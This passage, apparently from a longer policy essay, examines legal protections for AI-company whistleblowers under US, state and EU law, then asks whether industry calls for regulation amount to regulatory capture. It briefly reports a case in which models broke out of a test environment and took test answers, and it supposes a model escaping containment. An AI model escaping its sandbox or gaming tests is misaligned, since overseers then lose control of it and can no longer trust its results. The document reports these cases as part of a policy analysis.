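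In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to seek its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any right to a whistleblower reward. Since 2011 an SEC rule has prohibited anyone from impeding reports to the agency of possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to companies without listed shares. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements required employees to waive whistleblower rewards.

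The complainants didn't have to show that OpenAI had defrauded anyone, because the obstruction is itself a violation. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long worked on whistleblower law, also wrote to Altman about the agreements, according to his office. OpenAI told the *Post* that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the terms against criticism. But the SEC rule covers only reports about securities law, so it doesn't protect an employee who thinks a model is dangerous unless the company has also misled investors about the danger.

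Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
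3. It will let them raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding, since it would let an employee publish secrets. The signatories accepted that people should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. They addressed all four principles to the companies, which could adopt them and later drop them.

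### Dangers that break no law

"Right to Warn" also explains why its signatories couldn't rely on existing law. Ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories came from conduct that was not yet illegal. For example, a company may break no law by training a model it can't control.

Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry at a time. CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws for nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. The law that comes closest to covering AI companies is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting fraud at Enron. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the act may protect staff of listed companies whose disclosures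 involve securities fraud or a breach of SEC rules. Listed companies now include Anthropic as well as Google and Meta. If a company told investors that a model had passed a safety test it had failed, an employee who reported the lie might well have a case, but the employee would have none if the company told investors the truth and released the model anyway.

Narrow legal definitions have left some whistleblowers unprotected. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries.

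Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in as an example. They imagine an OpenAI employee who saw beforehand that the test environment was weak, thought the models endangered the public, and told a government body. They conclude it is unclear whether existing law would have protected that employee.

### California's SB 53

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American law written to protect AI workers who go to a government, a year after the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not punish a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or sign a contract that prevents those disclosures.

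A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities. It probably leaves out most engineers who make models more capable, the recruiters and lawyers who signed the July statement, and outside contractors. It also doesn't mention former employees, whom OpenAI's exit agreements were meant to silence.

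The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The hypothetical OpenAI employee could have argued that models able to break out of a test might cause harm on this scale. But the models only took test answers, and a court might think that this didn't support a prediction of catastrophe.

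The other ground is that the company has violated another part of SB 53. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risk. An employee who sees managers skip a test that the framework requires can therefore report a violation of law without showing that anybody was in danger. The CITP Blog post called for federal law to cover breaches of a company's internal safety protocols, and California law already covers them when the protocol is part of the published framework. This protection is limited because the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

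This second ground also helps people who are not covered employees. SB 53 leaves in place section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of law. A pretraining engineer can use it to report that the company broke its own framework, but not to report a danger that breaks no law. Winshell (2025) objects in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. That is a fair criticism of the protection for reporting lawful dangers, but "illusion" is too strong for the law as a whole.

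California's SB 53 protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't specify whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The list doesn't include newspapers or California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives reports of critical safety incidents, so a careful employee would write to the attorney general instead.

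If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. They must show that the disclosure was a contributing factor in how the company treated them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A judge can order the company to stop while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to do so. If the employee wins, the judge can make the company pay their legal fees. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million apply to breaches of its transparency rules, not to retaliation.

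Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to directors every quarter. Such a channel helps only if managers act on what they hear. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

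SB 53 also offers little protection to an employee worried about what the Pentagon does with a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section. Workers there rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, which since 2022 has protected reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody broke a law. It covers former employees and some contractors, and they can report to legislators as well as regulators. Workers normally have to try to tell their employer first, with exceptions such as imminent danger. Someone at an AI company's New York office may therefore have better protection under this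 general statute than a colleague in San Francisco has under SB 53.

Illinois, like New York, has a general whistleblower law that covers substantial and specific dangers. The Illinois Whistleblower Act has done so since January 2025, so an AI worker there doesn't depend on a frontier AI law for that protection. Sayidali and colleagues, however, treat New York as the exception among the states.

In the European Union, the 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and people who help a whistleblower. If a worker reports a breach and is then treated badly, the employer has to prove that it had other reasons. The directive covers only breaches of EU rules and conduct that defeats their purpose, so it doesn't protect workers who report other dangers. But the AI Act requires makers of the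 most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, so ignoring such a risk can be a breach.

The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. A worker can go to the press if the authorities have failed to act, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. This rule resembles the fourth principle of "Right to Warn", and no American law in the table below has a similar one. The protection works through the national laws of EU members, so it helps Mistral's staff in Paris much more than an engineer in California. The engineer could still report to the EU's AI Office, which opened an anonymous channel in November 2025, but could hardly count on European law to stop a dismissal in California.

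Google DeepMind's staff in London are outside the EU. Since the late 1990s, British law has protected workers who report that someone's health or safety is in danger, whether or not the danger is illegal.

| Law | Whom it protects | Lawful dangers | Telling the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Only catastrophic ones | No |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | No | No |
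| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | Yes | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Yes | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and others | Only if they defeat the purpose of EU rules | Under conditions |
| Proposed federal act | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | No |

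### The proposed federal law

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the US Senate in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Senator Coons's office (2025) said that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging people from going to the federal government, including Congress.

The bill would protect any employee or independent contractor, whatever their job, which is a much wider group than SB 53 covers. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. They could go to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress or a manager with power to act. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not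 decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights.

Gitau and colleagues, whose organisations support the bill, want several changes. They object to the words "failure to appropriately respond" because a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the poor response, and a company could cite any cosmetic measure as its response. The problem may be smaller than they suggest, because the bill also protects a person who reasonably believes that a violation has occurred. That person would only have to show good reason to think the response was inadequate. Still, the phrase gives the company's lawyers something to dispute, and the statute for federal employees omits it.

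Another objection is that the bill does not mention equity. A researcher might have a salary of $400,000 and $3 million in shares that will vest over the next two years. If the company fires her, she finds no other work, and she wins her case after two years, double back pay on her salary comes to $1.6 million. If she had kept quiet, she would have received $3.8 million in salary and shares. A court might add the shares, but Gitau and colleagues report that the case law on unvested equity is unsettled. They would name equity in the bill and forbid employers to retaliate through a worker's visa, a serious threat in an industry that hires from all over the world.

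They also want to protect outside evaluators, who may test a model without being employed or paid by the company that made it. This gap in protection will matter more if governments adopt Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators.

By June 2026 the Senate had taken no action on the bill since sending it to committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the whistleblower bill's best chance of a vote. A House discussion draft from Representative Trahan's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also includes whistleblower protections. By early October none of the three texts had become law, and Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety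 bills.

### Signing a petition

The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* disclosed no secrets and reported no violation, so whistleblower law largely doesn't apply to them. The First Amendment doesn't protect them from their employers either, because it restrains the government, not private companies.

AI workers in California have other protection. Section 1101 of the Labor Code forbids employers to make or enforce any rule that prevents employees from taking part in politics or controls their political activities. Section 1102 forbids employers to threaten employees with dismissal to make them follow, or stop following, a political course. In a 1979 case about gay employees of a telephone company, the state's Supreme Court held that political activity includes supporting a cause, not only taking part in parties and elections. That easily includes asking the US government for an international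 effort on AI.

An employee can sue for damages under these sections, and a violation is also a crime, although the maximum fine for a corporation is $5,000. Since 2024, California has presumed that an employer is retaliating if it punishes someone within 90 days of activity these sections protect, unless the employer can show otherwise. Retaliation is much harder to prove when a company passes over a signatory for promotion a year later, because the reason may never become known.

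New York's similar-sounding law would not help much here. It protects workers who run for office, campaign for a candidate or raise political funds in their own time, but not those who sign a statement about policy.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 applies in every state and protects employees, with or without a union, who act together for "mutual aid or protection". In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), a paper company in Texas had refused to let workers hand out a newsletter that urged colleagues to oppose a state right-to-work provision and criticised the president's veto of a higher minimum wage. The Supreme Court sided with the workers, holding that the law also protects employees who try to improve their situation as employees through channels outside the workplace, including appeals to legislators. But it added that the law no longer applies when the activity's connection to their interests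 as employees becomes too weak.

An appeal about public safety may be past that point. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, decided that federal labour law did not protect two nursing home employees who had called a state hotline because the building was too hot for the residents. The board's reason was that they had complained about the residents' conditions and not their own. By that reasoning, an AI worker who asks the government to prevent a catastrophe is acting for the public. A letter warning that automated research would put researchers out of work would have a stronger claim to protection than one warning that it could kill everyone.

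The act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline or direct others. That certainly excludes Pachocki and Kaplan, and probably many team leaders. The signatures that most persuade outsiders therefore tend to come from people whom federal labour law doesn't protect. California, where many of the signatories work, has a political activity law that does cover supervisors.

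### A letter, a report and a leak

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests models for a large AI company. She first signs a public letter asking for a law to slow AI development. Sections 1101 and 1102 protect her. Federal labour law might also protect her if she supervises nobody and the letter is closely enough related to working conditions. SB 53 does not apply because she has not reported anything to anyone on its list.

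Some weeks later a new model escapes from its test environment. The company's published framework requires a fix before staff use such a model widely, but her managers go ahead without one. She tells California's attorney general. This is her best-protected act, because her job makes her a covered employee and she can report both a catastrophic danger and a breach of the framework. She is protected even if she is wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause for her belief. If she had worked on pretraining instead, section 1102.5 would still protect her report of the breach.

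She may need to show the attorney general confidential test results. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She qualifies because the company broke its framework. If she had reported only a danger that broke no law, SB 53 would still have barred the company from punishing her, but her immunity under trade secret law would have been much less certain.

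Nothing seems to happen, so she gives the test data to a journalist. None of the American laws discussed here protects her when she does this. The company can fire her for breaking her confidentiality agreement and sue her over its trade secrets. California law lets the journalist refuse to name her, but the company may identify her from its own computer logs.

The leak also weakens her protection for the report. If the company fires her, it can argue that it would have fired her for the leak alone, and a proven leak may well meet the clear and convincing standard. She would have done better to send the journalist nothing confidential, or to speak only about her general concerns, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic. In an EU country, the directive might have protected the leak as well if the authorities had not acted within three months.

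### Claims of retaliation at AI companies

In the best-known cases, the employer disputes the worker's account of the departure. Google and Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, parted in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says the company told him that a memo he had sent the board about weak security was a major reason. OpenAI says the memo was not the reason and that he had leaked information.

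According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty itself sends a message to everyone still at the company.

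The federal bill would have covered Aschenbrenner's memo if it described a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, and OpenAI would then have had to prove its account of the leak. The executive's concern probably did not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, but she might have argued under the federal bill that the product posed a substantial danger to public health.

In March 2024, Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, about the company's image generator. He had found that the tool, built on an OpenAI model, could produce violent and sexual pictures. He says Microsoft's lawyers had earlier told him to delete an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. He still had his job when he wrote to the commission, and Microsoft soon blocked some of the prompts he had complained about.

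### Do protection and rewards bring people forward?

The best evidence comes from fraud, where American law often pays whistleblowers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. A likely reason is the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of the money. Health care companies bill the government constantly, so their employees can often use the Act. Industries differ in other ways, though, and the health care group was small. The study also found that in 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee alleged losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their duties changed.

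Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) later addressed part of the weakness by comparing regions of the United States where court decisions had made these lawsuits more or less rewarding. Better rewards led to more suits, and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the extra cases were not mostly frivolous.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Tips rose from about 3,000 in 2012 to more than 18,000 in 2023. But the number of tips is a poor measure of useful disclosures, because two people sent more than half of the roughly 25,000 tips in 2024.

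Rewards of this kind would be hard to copy for AI safety, because they come out of penalties and a company pays no penalty for a danger that is legal. Even the maximum $1 million fine for a single violation of SB 53 would not exceed the SEC's minimum for a reward. If California paid out 30% of that fine, the whistleblower would get $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo put at risk. The federal bill offers no reward.

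Money may also be the wrong motive to appeal to. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) asked about two thousand American employees whether they would report hypothetical misconduct under different laws. When people found the misconduct deeply wrong, a reward did little to make them more willing to report it and could even make them less willing. Employees who fear a catastrophe probably resemble this group. They might worry more about how a reward would look, since critics already suspect AI workers of exaggerating danger for gain.

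Reducing what workers stand to lose by speaking up could matter more. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees made more workplace safety complaints to the federal regulator when unemployment benefits became more generous. Those workers were reporting physical danger and could not expect a reward, so they are a closer comparison to AI workers than fraud whistleblowers are. But unemployment benefits replace little of an AI researcher's income. Secure equity would help someone in Kokotajlo's position more, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill mentions an employee's shares.

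## Do these appeals serve the companies' own interests?

Many readers of the July statement suspected a commercial motive. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, and a company can profit from a rule even when the rule binds it too.

### How a company gains from its own regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves the industry. He thought powerful industries seek rules from a government rather than cash because newcomers would arrive to share the cash, while a rule can keep them out. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted a new trunk airline since 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed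 with the trains.

Economists call this regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Fifty years later, a contributor to ProMarket objected that Stigler had overclaimed. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that rules can favour large firms even when they improve health or safety on balance. Established drug companies can afford the trials regulators require much more easily than small ones can, and many smaller banks closed after Congress tightened bank regulation in 2010.

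*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows that a large firm gains from an expensive rule if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own cost per unit. Suppose a large firm sells 100 million units a year, and a new rule adds $0.10 to its cost per unit and $1 to that of its small rivals. If the rivals cut production until the price has risen by $0.60, the large firm makes an extra $50 million a year. In the paper's extreme case, a compulsory standard shuts rivals out "while being virtually costless" to the firm that wanted it.

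A company also needs political support for such a rule. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because they sell more when the bars are shut. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied this story to AI, casting safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted licences as the bootleggers. Andreessen had interests of his own, since his firm invests in AI start-ups and later became a leading funder of the super PAC Leading the Future.

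O'Callahan, the Google engineer who signed the July statement, writes that he did so simply because he agreed with it, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly out of fear, because it would be disturbing if the signatories were right. He may well be right about his colleagues, but sincere appeals can still serve the companies' interests, just as the sincere Baptists in Yandle's alliance helped bootleggers make money.

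### Fixed costs and open models

David Sacks, the presidential adviser, has repeatedly made the capture argument. After Amodei proposed mandatory audits and evaluators in November, Sacks called them "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", as VandeHei and Allen report. He thought these requirements would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Sacks also objected to a proposal to count any model above 10^25 computing operations as frontier. He said this threshold was about a hundredth of what the leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reprints an earlier post, from October, in which he made a similar complaint, predicting that a bill Anthropic had drafted would "eventually sweep in most of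 Silicon Valley".

A rough calculation supports him on the costs. Training a model with 10^25 operations would take about 7 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, which comes to $14 million at $2 an hour. Training one with a hundred times as many operations would cost $1.4 billion. If testing and audits cost $3 million per model, they would add 21% to the small developer's computing costs and 0.2% to the large one's. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold applies to smaller companies every year.

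However, a fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive for a rival to serve one more customer. The large company gains only if the rival closes or never starts, a case that Hviid and Olczak examine in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*. A start-up with a small custom model rarely competes much with Anthropic. Adapting an existing model also takes far less than 10^25 operations, unless the law counts the computing that went into the original. And legislators can exempt small companies, as California did by applying SB 53's heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. An exemption carries a risk, though, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen point out in reply to Sacks.

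The theory fits better when the rivals make open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies have been warning officials about the risks of these models, and that companies with closed models stand to gain if officials examine open ones more closely. Amodei argues that once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't withdraw access or update the safeguards. He is right, and this makes open models more dangerous if they become capable enough. But a law requiring every developer to be able to shut down its model would come very close to Salop and Scheffman's extreme case. Anthropic could comply at almost no cost because it runs its models on computers it controls, while a company that had published its weights could not comply at all.

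### A cartel or an advertisement

Critics on the left suspect that the companies want a pause in spending. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast OpenAI and Anthropic are spending investors' money. They describe the companies' plan for a joint standards body as "cartelization". Matthew Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, likewise thinks people should worry about the industry's finances rather than an AI apocalypse.

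The suspicion that these appeals serve the companies' own interests is hard to dismiss, because the payoffs in a race for profit can look just like those in a race that endangers everyone. If each company buys chips mainly because its rivals do, all of them would save money by stopping together. Salop and Scheffman add that a rule can raise an industry's profits even if it raises every member's costs, provided that newcomers can't enter the market and customers will pay the higher price.

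The details of the proposals fit the cost-saving explanation less well. A company that mainly wanted to save money would ask for a limit on computing power. Amodei's waiting period limits what a company may do with a new model, but not how many chips it may buy. Altman's decision in September not to take OpenAI public in 2026 could support either view. He gave safety as the reason, according to Wimbish and Dayen. A company short of cash usually wants to sell shares sooner, but one with disappointing accounts might want a respectable reason to wait.

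Other critics call the warnings marketing. The New Republic's *Democrats Are Embracing AI for the Dumbest Possible Reason* accuses companies of building "an aura of inevitability" around artificial general intelligence, whether they present it as scary or exciting. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors. But the July signatories warned that people might be unable to control the systems, which would put off customers such as banks. Coxon's report that executives express more fear in private than to the press also counts against the marketing explanation, because executives using fear to advertise would express more of it in public.

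### Critics who find the companies too soft

Sacks thinks the companies exaggerate the danger to get rules, while Nate Soares thinks the July statement understates it. Besides objecting to its opening, Soares complained that the phrase "to realize AI's potential" implies AI is good and needs a little extra care, and that "security measures" implies ordinary engineering can solve the problem. In the critique, which Mowshowitz reprints, Soares was sure that every company's communications team had fought over the wording. He also thought the statement mentioned existing monitoring to pretend that the companies had things under control. Mowshowitz read that mention as a pitch to the White House, which is more likely, since the administration had begun the monitoring and the signatories wanted its help.

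In a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They objected that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark.

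Sacks and Soares could both be partly right, because a company can talk up the danger of AI in general while playing down the danger of its own systems. Anthropic comes close to this when it argues that the race is dangerous and that a careful company should lead it. The November statement fairly describes the gap between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct. But a company that races can still be right to ask for a law against racing, just as the hockey players who went without helmets were right to want a rule requiring them.

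### When a warning is evidence

A signature on a petition is evidence of real worry to the extent that a worried employee is more likely to sign than an opportunist. American courts use the same reasoning in one exception to their usual exclusion of second-hand testimony. They can admit a statement by someone who can't testify if it was so damaging to that person's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

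Suppose a reader thinks an employee is equally likely to be worried or opportunistic. If 60% of worried employees and 40% of opportunists would sign a mild petition, a signature raises the chance that the employee is worried from 50% to 60%. If the employee instead supports a bill the employer is fighting, which 20% of worried employees but only 1% of opportunists would do, the chance rises from 50% to about 95%.

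Making a sacrifice doesn't by itself show that a company is sincere. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that an action is evidence of a quality only if it is harder for people who lack that quality. If Anthropic gains at least as much in reputation from its six-week training delay as it loses by waiting, a cynical company would delay too.

The July signatories risked little by this standard. The statement binds nobody, so an employee who was privately against every possible slowdown could sign it without contradiction. Most of them were also agreeing with their management. More than a hundred employees took a larger risk in September 2024 when they backed California's SB 1047, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill. A signature from an employee of those three companies is better evidence of worry than most of the July signatures.

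Owning shares gives an ordinary employee little financial reason to support or oppose these appeals, because one signature barely changes the chance of a rule passing. Suppose an engineer has $3 million in shares and expects a pacing rule to cut their value by 20%, or $600,000. If her signature raises the chance of the rule passing by 1 in 100,000, it costs her an average of $6. If she expects the shares to rise by 20% instead, she gains $6. This weakens the critics' argument that shares give employees a reason to want rules that protect the company. It also weakens the defenders' argument that employees are speaking against their own interest because a slowdown could make their shares worth less. The critics' suspicion has more force against executives, since a founder may have billions in shares and direct access to a governor.

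Shares may matter more for how they influence employees' beliefs. Employees who own them have a reason to look for comforting arguments, because it is uncomfortable to think that the source of their wealth could kill people. Those who are worried anyway have resisted that pressure, but the same pressure makes it easy to believe that their own company is the responsible one.

The people who signed anonymously took almost no risk, and some presumably expected trouble if they signed openly, so their signatures are weak evidence of how much they would sacrifice. But they couldn't use the petition to please a manager or impress friends, so their signatures are fairly good evidence that they agree with the text.

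Evidence that the signatories are sincere removes one reason to ignore them, but it doesn't show that they are right, because people can risk their careers for mistaken beliefs. Their warnings could also be true even if they were opportunists.

### What the companies lobbied for

Anthropic and OpenAI have behaved differently when legislatures have considered actual bills. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred. After legislators accepted many of these amendments, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not ask him to sign it.

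Amodei gave his own account of this in a post in early December 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He thought the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and he wrote that the large companies hated it far more than they hate most legislation. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the company's letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the governor, who vetoed the bill anyway. His involvement was probably partly an attempt to rescue the bill and partly a company rewriting its own regulation.

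Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature passed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and had asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they followed certain federal or European arrangements. The bill would require fairly little change from Anthropic, since the company already published a safety framework and the law mainly made such frameworks compulsory.

Anthropic's later positions would have cost it more. Amodei wrote that after SB 53 the company promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. In Massachusetts, according to Axios, it backed a version with independent tests every six months, public reports on the results, and penalties that the attorney general could seek in court. Some weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. The two companies have similar products and the same rivals, so their support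 for quite different laws counts against the idea that they share one plan to capture their regulator.

The industry's political spending is also divided. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, from Sanders's Senate office, puts the industry's spending at more than $185 million and describes its purpose as making sure that government does nothing. Leading the Future, the super PAC that Greg Brockman stopped funding, is on that side. Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

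Most of the industry's money went to opponents of regulation, or at least of strict state laws. If regulatory capture were its main goal, we would expect most of the money to support regulation. The companies' critics can still say that Anthropic is the exception, and that its $20 million was an investment in rules it would help to write.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

The best evidence for that criticism appeared on 16 October 2026, when *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July.

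Both bills would make companies hire outside evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, could certify themselves, and would never have to meet a government standard. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The government could act only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more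 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it already was. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

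Safety advocates considered the draft too easy on Anthropic, and Sacks considered it too hard on start-ups. Both complaints can be true of a law with a low threshold and weak enforcement, because small developers would have to pay for audits while the largest companies would have little to fear from them. This would fit Stigler's argument that regulation tends to serve the industry it regulates, often by keeping out smaller or newer competitors.

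Hashim offers another explanation, that Anthropic wrote a bill to protect itself from a hostile administration that had targeted it. That explains why the bill gives the courts a powerful role, which a company that had spent the spring suing the government would want, but not why it lets evaluators certify themselves.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the draft put the company's existing policy framework into legal language for a few congressional offices, that its risk threshold came from California law, and that the wording on state laws needed revision. He compared the power to block a model with officials' emergency powers over dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that in a workplace emergency a court can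 issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer, and that AI needs at least this, since some mistakes would be permanent. He is right that Anthropic's own comparison supports a faster procedure than the one the company drafted.

Amodei took responsibility in his December post. He conceded that the text had looked too much like a finished bill and had overridden too much state law. He said he had never read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law, and that he would have read every word twice if it had been. The admission drew a lot of anger online. The excuse is plausible, and his public proposals in November were much stricter than the draft. But congressional staff often build on the text they are given, so a weak draft could have become a weak law whether or not he had read it.

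The leak is much stronger evidence about Anthropic's policy team and management than about the more than 500 Anthropic employees who signed in July, most of whom do not draft legislation.

### Signs that would separate the motives

Some observations would be much more likely if the appeals were sincere than if they were a business strategy.

| Sign of sincerity | What is known by December 2026 |
|---|---|
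| A company supports a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals | Unclear. A waiting period would slow the leading companies most, but would also make it harder to overtake them. |
| It wants the same law in private as in public | No for Anthropic in October. Its leaked draft was weaker than its public position. |
| It would let officials tighten the rules later | No in the leaked draft, which gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards. |
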